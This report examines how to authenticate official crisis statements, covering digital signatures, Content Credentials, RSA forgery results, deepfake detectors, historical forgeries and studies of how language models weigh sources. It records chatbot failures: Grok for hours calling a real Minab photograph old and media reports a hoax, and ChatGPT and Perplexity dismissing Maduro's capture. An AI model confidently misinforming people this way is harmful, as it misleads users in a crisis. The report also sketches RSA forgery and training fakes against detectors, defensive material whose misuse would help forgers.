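Checking who sent the message would have been enough to expose a deepfake of Ukraine's president in March 2022. The video, which appeared briefly on the news website Ukraine 24, showed Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) notes that his office disowned it immediately and had warned of such a fake before the war. The paper also says that soldiers who learn to distrust messages from their leaders may ignore a genuine order. An authentication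 code protects against that as well, because it gives them a reason to believe the order.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature ties an exact text to a secret number called a private key. The process has six steps:

1. The office's software runs the statement through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number called a digest. Changing a single comma produces a different digest.
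2. The software combines the digest with the office's private key. The result is the signature.
3. The office publishes the statement, the signature and a certificate. In the certificate, an outside body called a certificate authority vouches that a matching public key belongs to the office.
4. The recipient's software computes a fresh digest from the text it received.
5. It applies the public key to the signature and checks that the result equals the fresh digest.
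6. It checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and that the authority has not since revoked it.

A small example shows how RSA, a widely used signature method, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7 and the digest is 4. To sign, the office raises 4 to the power of 7, which is 16,384, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. To check the signature, the recipient raises 16 to the power of 3, which is 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest, so the signature is valid.

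A forger who knows only 33 and 3 needs to find the private key, 7. This is easy because 33 is small enough to factor into 3 and 11, and the private key can be calculated from those factors. Real keys use a number with hundreds of digits, which is extremely hard to factor if the office generated it properly. Some offices and companies don't generate theirs properly, and Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes hundreds of real keys with so many zeros in a predictable pattern that an attacker could factor them quickly.

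A valid signature is good evidence that someone with the private key signed the message, but it is no evidence that the message is true. Wright's post would have passed the check. A forger can also recirculate a genuine threat from an earlier crisis with its signature intact, so the signed text needs to include the date and the addressee.

### Content Credentials

The C2PA standard applies the same method to photographs, recordings and documents, and is maintained by an industry coalition also called C2PA. A camera or editing program combines a digest of the picture or sound with facts such as the time, the device and any changes. It signs this information with its private key to produce a signed record called a Content Credential. A viewer's software later recomputes the digest and checks the signature and certificate. If someone has altered the file without updating the record, the digests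 no longer match.

A provenance record often identifies a device or program, not a speaker. A camera's signature shows that the camera took the picture, but not who the man at the lectern is. For an official statement, the useful signature is the ministry's own. C2PA (2025) also states that a credential shows only whether the record is well formed and intact, not whether its contents are "true".

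Signing systems can also have implementation flaws. In 2025 someone discovered a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera that let users combine an inauthentic image with an authentic photograph and get a valid signature, according to Wikiwand's *Content Credentials*. Nikon revoked the certificates. A system that had already recorded such an image's signature as valid would have needed to check it again. C2PA now runs a conformity programme for products that create and read credentials and for authorities that issue certificates. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes inclusion on the organisation's public list as an independent sign that a product meets minimum security requirements.

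The most common failure is that the record is missing. Social media platforms often strip it out when they process an upload, and it is also lost when someone takes a screenshot or records a screen with a phone.

### Which governments sign

Few governments are known to sign the kind of statement that matters in a crisis. The clearest example is the US embassy in Conakry, Guinea, which publishes images with Content Credentials and an invisible watermark. Guineans can check whether a picture came from the embassy even if someone has removed the Content Credentials. This account comes from Digimarc, which supplies the watermark, and covers only this embassy's images. The embassy had reason to act, since fake videos of the French ambassador were circulating in early 2025.

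Official gazettes have carried digital signatures for years. The European Union puts an electronic seal on its *Official Journal*, and the US Government Publishing Office signs its PDF copies of laws. But governments announce threats and military alerts from podiums, in phone calls and on social media, mostly without any signature that a recipient can check.

A missing signature means almost nothing for most offices, but it would be a serious warning on a message attributed to an office that signs everything. An AI system can use a missing signature as evidence only if someone keeps an up-to-date record of whether each office normally signs its messages.

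### What the RSA results mean for old signatures

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published one result on forging RSA signatures and another on finding RSA private keys, both for 1,024-bit keys, a size that was once standard.

The small example above shows why forgery is possible. The signature on 2 is 29. Squaring 29 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, which is the signature on 4. Someone who persuades the office to sign 2 can then work out its signature on 4 without the private key. Real systems guard against this by adding fixed formatting, called padding, to the digest before signing it. A method from 2007 develops the same weakness into a general attack. In September 2026, researchers announced that they had carried it out on a 1,024-bit key over five months, using computation equivalent to 1,380 years on a single processor core. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*,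 stressed that the attack did not recover the key and worked only on signatures without padding.

DeepMind's AI agents repeated an attack that forges RSA signatures, using 391 core-years of computing in just over three days. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, explains that the new version also works against one common kind of padding if the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes going into the signature. But the attacker must first get the signing device to answer about four billion requests, and the attack does not apply if the device computes the digest itself. The DeepMind team used a software simulation of such a device and reported no attack on a system in use.

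The second result is a design for factoring many keys in bulk, which nobody has yet put into practice. Breaking one 1,024-bit key directly would take between 500,000 and a million core-years, or roughly 20 to 40 months on the 300,000 cores that DeepMind used at its peak. The bulk design begins with shared preparation that takes about as much computing as breaking one key. Each further key would then take about one-thirtieth as much, or three to six weeks on the same machines, which a wealthy state could afford.

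Old signatures can still be genuine despite these results, which matter most when a document, such as a secret promise from 2008 with a valid 1,024-bit signature, first surfaces during a crisis. Whoever has the key today can put any date on a forgery. An archived copy that can be shown to have existed years ago, or a timestamp from an independent service with a stronger key, is now better evidence than the signature. According to Antipov, NIST has long barred new signatures with keys of this size but allows organisations to verify old ones. That rule is reasonable for archives but risky when nobody has seen the document before.

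Larger RSA keys, of 2,048 bits and above, remain secure, as Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December US agencies disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On 3 December NIST urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. An AI system should record the method and key length behind every valid signature, so that analysts can find the affected documents when such advice changes.

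### How detectors and watermark readers work

Most official statements arrive without a signature, so analysts often examine the recording itself. Byman and colleagues describe several clues that a detector can use. A careless forger may leave the wrong location in the file's hidden data. The edge between a face and its background may look unnatural, or the image may lack the faint traces that a particular camera leaves. In video, software can track points such as the tip of the nose and test whether the face moves in step with the sound. Many detectors learn such patterns from large sets of genuine and fake recordings and give each recording they check a score.

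Forgers can use deepfake detectors to improve their fakes. In one common design for making deepfakes, a program called the generator produces fakes while a second program tries to spot them, and the generator improves until the second program fails. A forger who obtains a new detector can use it as the second program and train the generator until its fakes pass. Byman and colleagues compare this to the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software.

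A watermark reader works only if the company behind an image generator marks its output. Google's image generators, for instance, add an invisible pattern called SynthID to their images, which Google's reader can detect. During the Iran war, the Iranian embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the reader confirmed Google's AI had made the image. A positive reading is strong evidence that an image is AI-generated, but a negative one shows very little, because the forger may have used another company's generator or one with no watermark.

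A recording made with AI can still come from the person it shows. Early in the same war, Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a video in which he appeared to tell Iranians in Farsi to "take to the streets". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the footage was real but the audio was AI-generated (Netanyahu does not speak Farsi). An AI system that discarded the clip as a deepfake would have missed a call for an uprising from the Israeli prime minister's account.

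### How often detectors are wrong

Deepfake detectors that do well in the laboratory do much worse on recordings from real life. Deepfake-Eval-2024 (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) is a test collection of genuine and fake material that circulated online in 2024. Freely available detectors scored 45 to 50% lower on it than on older collections, on a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from genuine recordings. Commercial products did better, but did not match human forensic analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since 2024, so these figures are a reason for caution but do not measure how well current products work.

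A high score from one detector is also weaker evidence than it seems. One detector correctly gave the Jaishankar fake 99.4%, but another rated a genuine video of Netanyahu as 96.9% AI-generated. Only other evidence, such as the original footage of Jaishankar, distinguished the fake from the genuine video.

A low score doesn't prove that a statement is authentic either. The forger may have used a new generator or trained against the detector, and compression by a messaging app may have removed the traces. Many false items also contain nothing artificial. The EBU describes a viral clip from March 2026 that supposedly showed the aftermath of a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh but was real footage of an earlier car accident. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the news agency AFP published more than 500 debunks in roughly the first month of the war, and that only between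 a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI. A perfect deepfake detector would have missed at least three-quarters of those falsehoods, and it would also have missed the 2008 hoax call if the caller was simply a man putting on a voice.

### Netanyahu's sixth finger

In March 2026 a rumour spread that Netanyahu had died or been wounded in an Iranian strike, and that Israel was hiding it with an AI double. The supposed proof was a genuine video in which he seemed to have six fingers. One post making the claim drew nearly five million views. Forensic researchers soon explained that a trick of the light had made part of his palm look like an extra finger, but their explanation did little to counter the rumour. Extra fingers were by then a poor sign of AI generation, since the best image generators had mostly stopped producing them.

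A few days later Netanyahu posted a video from a coffee shop and held up both hands. Sceptics asked why his cup stayed full after a large sip, and pointed to the detector that had scored the clip at 96.9%. Other detectors reached the opposite conclusion. He appeared in a third video with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and people online began comparing the shape of his ears with how they looked in older pictures. Chopra quotes the AI researcher Thomas Nowotny, who would now put photos, video and audio "on the same footing as hearsay".

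A foreign ministry would have urgently needed to know whether the head of a government at war was alive, and the fingers, cup and ears were a bad way to find out. The third video offered a better way, because Huckabee could say whether he had met Netanyahu, and his own government could ask him. An AI system with access to the clips but not to the ambassador should have pointed this out and treated the disagreement between detectors as a sign that they could not settle the question.

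### Grok and the Minab photograph

The strike on the Minab school on 28 February 2026 killed at least 168 people, many of them children. RTVE and other broadcasters published a real photograph of the destruction. Social media users claimed that the picture was fake or came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. Some asked the chatbot Grok to check, and it wrongly answered that the image was old. An investigation by RTVE's Montserrat Rigall, summarised by the EBU, found that Grok repeated the error for hours and called the media reports a hoax, while accepting messages from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence.

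Journalists located the school by matching satellite images to two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings with signs in Farsi, then comparing the area with eyewitness videos. A general chatbot may do none of this before it answers, and its reply sounds equally confident whether or not it has checked. A decision-support AI that reports an image as "old" should have to produce the earlier copy. If it can't, it should mark the entry "not verified", however many users insist otherwise.

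### The Marcos audio

In April 2024, a YouTube channel called Dapat Balita posted a slideshow of Chinese and Philippine ships, with a cloned voice of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. saying he had told his soldiers to "retaliate against China if necessary". The Philippines and China were in a tense dispute over the South China Sea, and annual Philippine military exercises with the United States were about to begin, so such an order did not sound absurd.

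The president's communications office used Facebook to deny the recording on the evening of 23 April, probably three to four days after the clip first went online. This estimate comes from Zagrusvon's (2025) master's dissertation, *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat*, and is approximate because the original video and its channel are no longer on YouTube. Zagrusvon found no AI warning labels or banners visible to the public. Major Philippine news organisations passed on the denial within hours, so most of the delay came before the government spoke.

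An analyst could have written a first report within minutes, without waiting for the denial or a detector's result. The clip came from a channel with no known link to the presidency, and nobody had shown who controlled it. Presidents do not normally send orders to their armed forces through YouTube slideshows. The report could have said that an unofficial channel had posted audio of unknown origin, and that there was no evidence that Marcos had given the order. The audio could still have been a leak of a genuine private conversation, which would also arrive through an unofficial channel. To test that, an analyst would have to ask who made the recording, when and where, and how it reached the person who posted it.

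## Judging whether the content is plausible

Sometimes, as with the Marcos audio, an analyst can learn little about a message from its channel and must rely mainly on its words. The analyst can check them for errors, such as a wrong name, an impossible date or a claim that troops have left barracks they are still in. The analyst can also ask whether the statement fits what that government might be expected to say. An AI system should report the two results separately, because an error can expose a forgery outright, whereas a competent forger will have made the statement fit expectations.

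### Checking the details

| Detail | What to compare it with | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Names and titles | A list of who held each office on the date of the statement | A model's training data may be older than the last reshuffle |
| Dates and places | Calendars, travel schedules and witnesses | Time zones and late publication produce false mismatches |
| Format | Genuine documents from the same office and period | Offices change their templates, and forgers copy them |
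| Language | The text in its original language | Officials make mistakes, and translation hides a forger's |
| Actions | What ships, aircraft, troops and embassies are doing | Preparations may be secret or may not have begun |

These comparisons are better at exposing a fake than at confirming a genuine statement. A letter signed in the name of someone who left office years earlier needs an explanation, but a correct name is weak evidence because a forger could have looked it up. Correct grammar has also lost most of its value as evidence, since any forger can now use a language model to write fluent official prose.

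### A nuclear threat to the wrong country's minister

In December 2016 the website AWD News published a story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent ground troops to Syria. On 23 December Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry replied the next day that nobody had made the threat. Meyer's *Fake News, Real Consequences* reports that Asif later deleted his tweet.

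The story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, but The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* pointed out that he had left the defence ministry in May. His successor was Avigdor Liberman. Dawn also noticed that the story's headline quoted the "Israeli Defense Minister" while its first paragraph quoted a former one. Either error was reason enough to wait. A language model whose training data ended before May 2016 would have accepted Ya'alon's name, so a system needs a dated list of office-holders to check against.

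The threat also failed the second check. Israel has never publicly confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and an open threat to use them would have broken with decades of policy.

A senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry complained that Asif did not seem to have consulted anyone. Asif's tweet was a genuine statement from a minister of a nuclear-armed state, but it looked less official than many forgeries because it shortened "defence minister" to "def min". An Israeli analyst who judged it by its style might have dismissed it. Meyer warns that a similar mistake during a nuclear standoff could be disastrous. In 2016 the two countries were not in a crisis and the exchange ended within days, so the episode shows only that a crude fake can provoke a minister into making a threat.

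### The Niger letters

The Niger letters were forged documents that seemed to show Niger agreeing to sell uranium to Iraq in 2000. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the US-led invasion of Iraq, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the UN Security Council that the letters were not authentic. According to VOA, the agency had compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government.

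The errors were obvious. Sources told CNN (2003) that one letter had a "childlike" signature that was clearly not that of Niger's president. Another, dated October 2000, was on paper from a 1980s military government and had the signature of a former foreign minister. He had been out of office since 1989, according to Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, a page critical of the Bush administration.

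US officials had copies for five months before the IAEA announced its finding. A declassified CIA chronology, attached to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, shows how little anyone examined them:

- February 2002: The CIA noted that the story came from a single foreign intelligence service and lacked crucial details.
- 9 October 2002: An Italian journalist gave copies of the letters to the US embassy in Rome. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for them.
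- Mid-October: The State Department's intelligence bureau expressed doubts about the deal and offered the CIA copies. The CIA did not press for them.
- January 2003: The bureau warned that the letters were probably forgeries. A CIA officer then discovered that the agency had no copies. On 28 January President Bush told Congress that Britain had learned of Iraqi attempts to get uranium from Africa.
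- 4 February: The United States sent copies in the original language to its mission at the IAEA, which passed them on.
- 7 February: The CIA received a translation, which did not reproduce the errors of format and grammar.
- 3 March: The IAEA gave American officials its analysis. Eight days later the CIA's *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted the finding.

The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that a Senate committee criticised the CIA for this delay. Analysts probably delayed partly because the story sounded right. Most US intelligence agencies already believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and Iraq had bought uranium from Niger in the early 1980s. According to the CIA, the reports of new purchases were not essential to that belief, so analysts had less reason to inspect the letters.

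France's apparently independent support was a case of circular reporting. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that his government believed the reports of an attempted purchase, but an IAEA official later explained that the French had based their assessment on the same letters.

American officials did check one related claim against the physical evidence. Two sources had told US Navy investigators that uranium sold to Iraq was waiting in barrels at a port in Benin. In February 2003 an American official examined the warehouses and found cotton.

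The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) calls the specific allegations unfounded, but adds that the forgery did not show that Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

### Why a good fit proves little

In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, used psychology to explain why deception works. He argued that people form beliefs quickly, give them up slowly and interpret new information to fit them. A deceiver therefore has a better chance of strengthening a belief the target already holds than of creating a new one. In 1944, for example, the Allies encouraged the German belief that the main invasion of France would come at the Pas-de-Calais. Germany kept strong forces there for weeks after the Normandy landings.

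Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) advises analysts to judge such evidence by how likely it would be under each possible explanation. A high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill, but it does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause fever. Similarly, an analyst would expect a threat to sound like Moscow whether Moscow or a skilled forger wrote it. The closer the probability of that resemblance is in the two cases, the less it helps the analyst determine who wrote the threat. Heuer also warned against ruling out deception merely because nobody has seen signs of it, since a well-planned deception leaves few.

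News coverage helps a forger choose a believable subject. In August 2016 a false report claimed that the United States had moved its nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. After the failed coup in Turkey that July, several experts had publicly argued for removing the weapons. Meyer thinks this debate made the false report believable. Secrecy helped too, because governments often refuse to confirm or deny where nuclear weapons are.

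Language models make this kind of tailoring easier. A forger can ask a public model to write the threat that a particular government would be most likely to make. If a ministry's system runs on a similar model, it may rate the forgery as highly plausible only because both models learned from the same news.

### Words and actions

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence that governments have about each other into signals and indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note or a threat, gets its meaning from shared convention, and a government can issue one as easily when it is lying as when it is sincere. An index is evidence that observers believe is tied to a government's capabilities or intentions. Moving fuel, munitions and field hospitals to a border is an index of preparation for war.

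Indices are harder to fake, but Jervis thought it was still possible. A government that knows others are watching its border can move troops there as a bluff. An outside forger can imitate a foreign minister's voice but cannot move that country's troops. The lack of any Indian mobilisation in 2008 was therefore good evidence against the threat President Zardari received, although it could not rule out a missile strike, which needs little visible preparation.

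An AI system can test a statement by listing what else should be happening if it is true, and then checking for those events. If a government announces it is closing its airspace, for instance, airliners should be turning back. The system also has to check whether the same activity would be happening even if the statement were false. The fake Marcos order appeared just before annual military exercises, so troop movements that week would have seemed to confirm it.

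### The case for using plausibility anyway

An analyst who ignored plausibility altogether would believe anything on an official website, including the remarks falsely attributed to the emir of Qatar. Judging plausibility is also quick and doesn't require the supposed sender's help.

Many forgers are careless, and experts catch their mistakes. When a State Department analyst first saw the Niger letters, he noticed a stamp that looked "a bit funky", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'*. The letters came with a paper describing a joint military campaign by Iraq and Iran against world powers, run from Niger's embassy in Rome. Iraq and Iran had fought each other for eight years in the 1980s, and he found the plan "completely implausible". Because the papers came from one source and looked alike, he suspected all of them. He was right, and his bureau had raised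 its doubts months before the IAEA found that the letters were not authentic.

A fake that repeats a government's known position is easy to believe but gives nobody a reason to act. To provoke an alert or a retaliatory strike, a forger usually has to add something new, and the addition is the part most likely to conflict with what experts know.

Some evidence suggests that a model's expectations contain useful information. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about events within about a day of the BBC reporting them, after the models' training had ended. Each question had five possible answers, so random guessing would get 20% right. In a test with web search turned off, the chatbots scored between 51% and 61%, though clues in the wording may explain some of that success. With search on, they scored 89% to 97%,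 so looking up the answer worked much better than judging which one seemed likely.

Plausibility is most useful for deciding how much checking a statement needs. A routine message from a known account may need little, while a threat of war that contradicts yesterday's policy needs a call-back even if it arrives through an official channel. The analyst should not reject the threat just because it is surprising.

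### The Zimmermann telegram

On 16 January 1917, Germany's foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram through Washington to his envoy in Mexico. It proposed an alliance if the United States entered the First World War, and offered to help Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers intercepted it, and Britain gave the text to the US government in late February. American newspapers published it on 1 March.

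Many Americans thought the Zimmermann Telegram was a British forgery, and they had sensible reasons. Britain badly wanted the United States to join the war, and the text had come from British intelligence. Mexico was in the middle of a revolution and had little chance of conquering Texas.

The offer made more sense in Berlin. Germany was about to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which its leaders knew might bring the Americans into the war, and a conflict with Mexico would keep American troops at home. Readers who did not know this reasoning wrongly assumed that Germany could not have proposed such a reckless plan.

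The US government had better evidence that the message was genuine than the plausibility of the plan. Germany's ambassador in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico by commercial telegraph, and the State Department obtained the telegraph company's coded copy. An American diplomat in London then deciphered it with British help. On 3 March, Zimmermann confirmed that he had sent it. The United States declared war on Germany in April, although German submarine attacks on American ships were also a major cause.

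### What chatbots said about Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Jacobson and Ramirez Uribe, 2026, *Fact-checking Donald Trump following U.S. attacks on Venezuela*). Within hours, *Wired* asked several chatbots about the capture. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", and Perplexity's answer suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

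The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had training data only up to September 2024, before Trump won that year's election and a year before the United States began attacking boats near Venezuela. Those attacks had killed more than 100 people by January 2026. The capture surprised even people who had followed them, and it seemed far less likely based on the model's training data alone.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, blames the models' dependence on their training data. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that the fault was instead a failure to search. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. They conclude that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search. Marcus suspects that OpenAI had fixed this particular answer within hours, which might also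 explain the later success. The two explanations of the original error are compatible, since a search could have made up for the old training data.

Other tests gave different results. Republic World (2026) reported on 5 January that Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture, while ChatGPT found the news reports but treated them as speculative. The question was worded differently from *Wired*'s, and these systems' answers can change from one hour to the next.

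A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the software made the error because it had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer computing resources. If the surprising subject triggered that flag, Perplexity gave fewer resources to the kind of question that most needed a search, which is worrying for anyone designing a crisis system.

Heuer described a similar error in people. An analyst who is alert to deception can dismiss any unwelcome evidence as a trick, and so never has to revise a belief. A warning to watch for fabricated statements could have the same effect on an AI system. When a report conflicts with its training data, the system should search for the latest information. If it cannot search, it should state when its training data ends and leave the question open.

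Chatbots with working search seem to make this error only occasionally. In the main test by Suzgun and colleagues, chatbots put their own reasoning or prior beliefs ahead of the evidence they had found in about 1% of answers (123 of 12,600). They were much worse at rejecting false premises. When the researchers altered a fact in the question, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

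Chatbots may resist better-known falsehoods more easily. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and found that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". However, a chatbot that called every surprising claim false would also do well on this test, and it would wrongly reject the true news about Maduro. Controlled experiments that vary the source and the content separately can distinguish good judgement from general disbelief.

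### The eve of the Iran war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested how five language models interpreted the lead-up to the 2026 Iran war and its first week. For each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, they gave the models news articles published before that moment and asked them what would happen next and how probable each answer was. The war began after the models' training data ended, so the outcome was not in that data.

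The first moment was 27 February, the day before the American and Israeli strikes. The news contained two conflicting kinds of evidence. The United States had assembled a very large force in the region, while Omani mediators were reporting "significant progress" in talks between Washington and Tehran. These probabilities follow from the accuracy scores that the researchers published:

| Model | US likely to strike Iran | US could put sanctions or diplomacy before force |
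|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 65% |

All five models rated strikes as likely, but three also gave diplomacy a better than even chance of coming first. GPT-5.4 gave weight to the reported progress and treated the military build-up as Trump's way of gaining leverage. Claude treated the build-up as having created its own momentum. In Jervis's terms, GPT-5.4 relied more on signals and Claude more on an index.

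Claude's view proved closer to events, but one crisis cannot show that its way of judging is better in general. Governments sometimes assemble forces to strengthen their position in talks, and a model that always predicted war would also have looked right on 27 February. The researchers also worded the second question around what the United States "could" do, which encourages a higher number, and they put each question to each model only once.

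The study's attempt to exclude hindsight was also flawed. In its published answer for 28 February about whether Iran would retaliate, Claude names Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's new supreme leader, but the study's own timeline dates his appointment to 3 March. The material evidently included some later text, perhaps because news sites had updated old articles before the researchers downloaded them. Later text could also have affected the answers for 27 February.

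The mediators' statements were real, so the study did not test whether models can detect a forgery. But a model that relies heavily on reports of diplomatic progress could be misled by a fabricated one. Questions about what governments intended were also among the harder ones. Li and colleagues scored each model by how close its probabilities were to the actual outcomes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.5. The average was 0.79 for questions about energy and trade, but 0.67 for those about political signals and leadership.

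A model with older training data can mistake real news for a simulation. In its published reasoning, Qwen first described the articles as "simulated future news from 2026". It then treated them as current and put the chance of Iranian retaliation at 90%, and Iran retaliated the same day.

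## How language models weigh sources against content

When ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture, its old training data conflicted with the news. In a crisis, a model may also be given reports that contradict each other, such as a ministry's announcement and an eyewitness account. Four groups of researchers published experiments on such conflicts in 2026. The source's name often changed the models' answers, but many models gave little weight to the source's reliability, and some adopted whichever claim appeared more often. The researchers always told or showed the models who had made each claim, so no model had to work out whether the named source had really made it, which is the central question about a forged statement.

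### Identifying the better source and relying on it

A model can correctly identify the more reliable of two sources and then ignore the difference. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, showed this with 13 models and 500 fictional cases. In one of them, two sources disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The test has three steps:

1. The model reads both reports and each source's record in eight earlier cases. The upper-cabinet source was right in seven of them, the lower-cabinet source in four. The model chooses a cabinet.
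2. In a new conversation, the model reads the same case with the two records exchanged and chooses again.
3. In further conversations, the model is simply asked which source has the better record.

The score is the percentage of cases in which the model sides with the lower-cabinet source when that source has the better record, minus the percentage when it has the worse one. A model that sided with the source in 199 of 300 cases when the source had the better record, and in 100 of 300 when it had the worse one, would score 33 percentage points. A score of 0 means that exchanging the records made no overall difference, and 100 means that the model always followed the better record.

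Eight of the models identified the better record at least 98% of the time. Their scores on the 300 most tightly controlled cases covered the whole range:

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of exchanging the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
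| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Neither cabinet counts as the right answer. Both reports omit part of the binder's number, so a model has some reason to doubt both. But it has to choose, and a source that was right seven times out of eight is a better guide than one that was no more accurate than chance. A score near 0 is therefore hard to defend.

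Newer models did not always do better. GPT-6 Sol followed the records completely where GPT-5.4 had almost ignored them, but Qwen3.8-27B scored lower than Qwen3.6-27B. A ministry that replaces the model in its system therefore can't assume the new one will weigh sources the same way. The Qwen models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, while the commercial models used their providers' settings, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

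Some models also reported a difference in accuracy between sources when there was none. When both sources had been right in seven of eight cases, GPT-5.4 identified the tie only 4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 32%. Grok 4.3 always identified it.

When the researchers added a trusted record that settled where the binder was, every model except the two smallest answered at least 96% of cases correctly. This is encouraging for a system that can obtain such explicit confirmation, provided the confirmation is sound.

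Real sources had even less effect. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. They then told the model that a particular news website gave a figure, which was either correct or off by a factor of two or three, and asked again. They ran nearly 670,000 trials with 132 real websites, chosen to cover a wide range of reliability and popularity.

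A model that judged sources well would move further from its first answer when a more reliable website contradicted it. For each of the 13 models, the correlation between a website's reliability and how far the model moved was between 0.02 and 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. In matched pairs of trials, the models moved further for the more reliable website only 51% or 52% of the time.

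The models misjudged the websites, which was part of the problem. When they were asked to rate each website first, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with a combined score from professional raters. The models also used their own ratings inconsistently. The correlation between a model's rating of a website and how far its answer then moved was only 0.46.

Larger and newer models were generally better at keeping a correct answer when a source contradicted it. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 58% of the time and GPT-5 92%. The two models were almost equally sensitive to the source's reliability, at 0.026 and 0.032. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model notice a doubtful claim, but judging a website takes knowledge of that particular site, which training may not supply. The newest model in their study was GPT-5, so their results don't cover the models that followed the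 records most closely in the binder test.

### Which labels carry weight

Naming a government body as the source of a claim can make a language model more likely to accept it, even when that body is fictional. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables that differed in one fact. In one pair, a table from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" gives a date of birth for a woman named Sarah Kim, and a table with no named source gives a different date. Both the woman and the registry are invented, so the models could not have learned about them in training. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added the source names.

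All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one without. Government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. This ranking is a reasonable default for a date of birth, because civil registries usually have the records. But the models had no evidence that the registry had issued the table or even existed, so a forger who types a believable agency name at the top of a document gets the same advantage.

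The models also answered questions that they had no good way to settle. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%, and seven of those gave it less than 4%. The other four gave it between 40% and 56%. Those four were among the larger models, but the largest OLMo model gave it only 0.2%. All 13 were open models from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Newer models may decline more often. A developer should still check that a system can return "unresolved" when two official-looking documents conflict.

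Schuster and colleagues found that models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. With real websites, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that how far the models moved correlated more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), although both effects were tiny. The researchers suspect that models learn to use popularity as a shortcut for judging trustworthiness.

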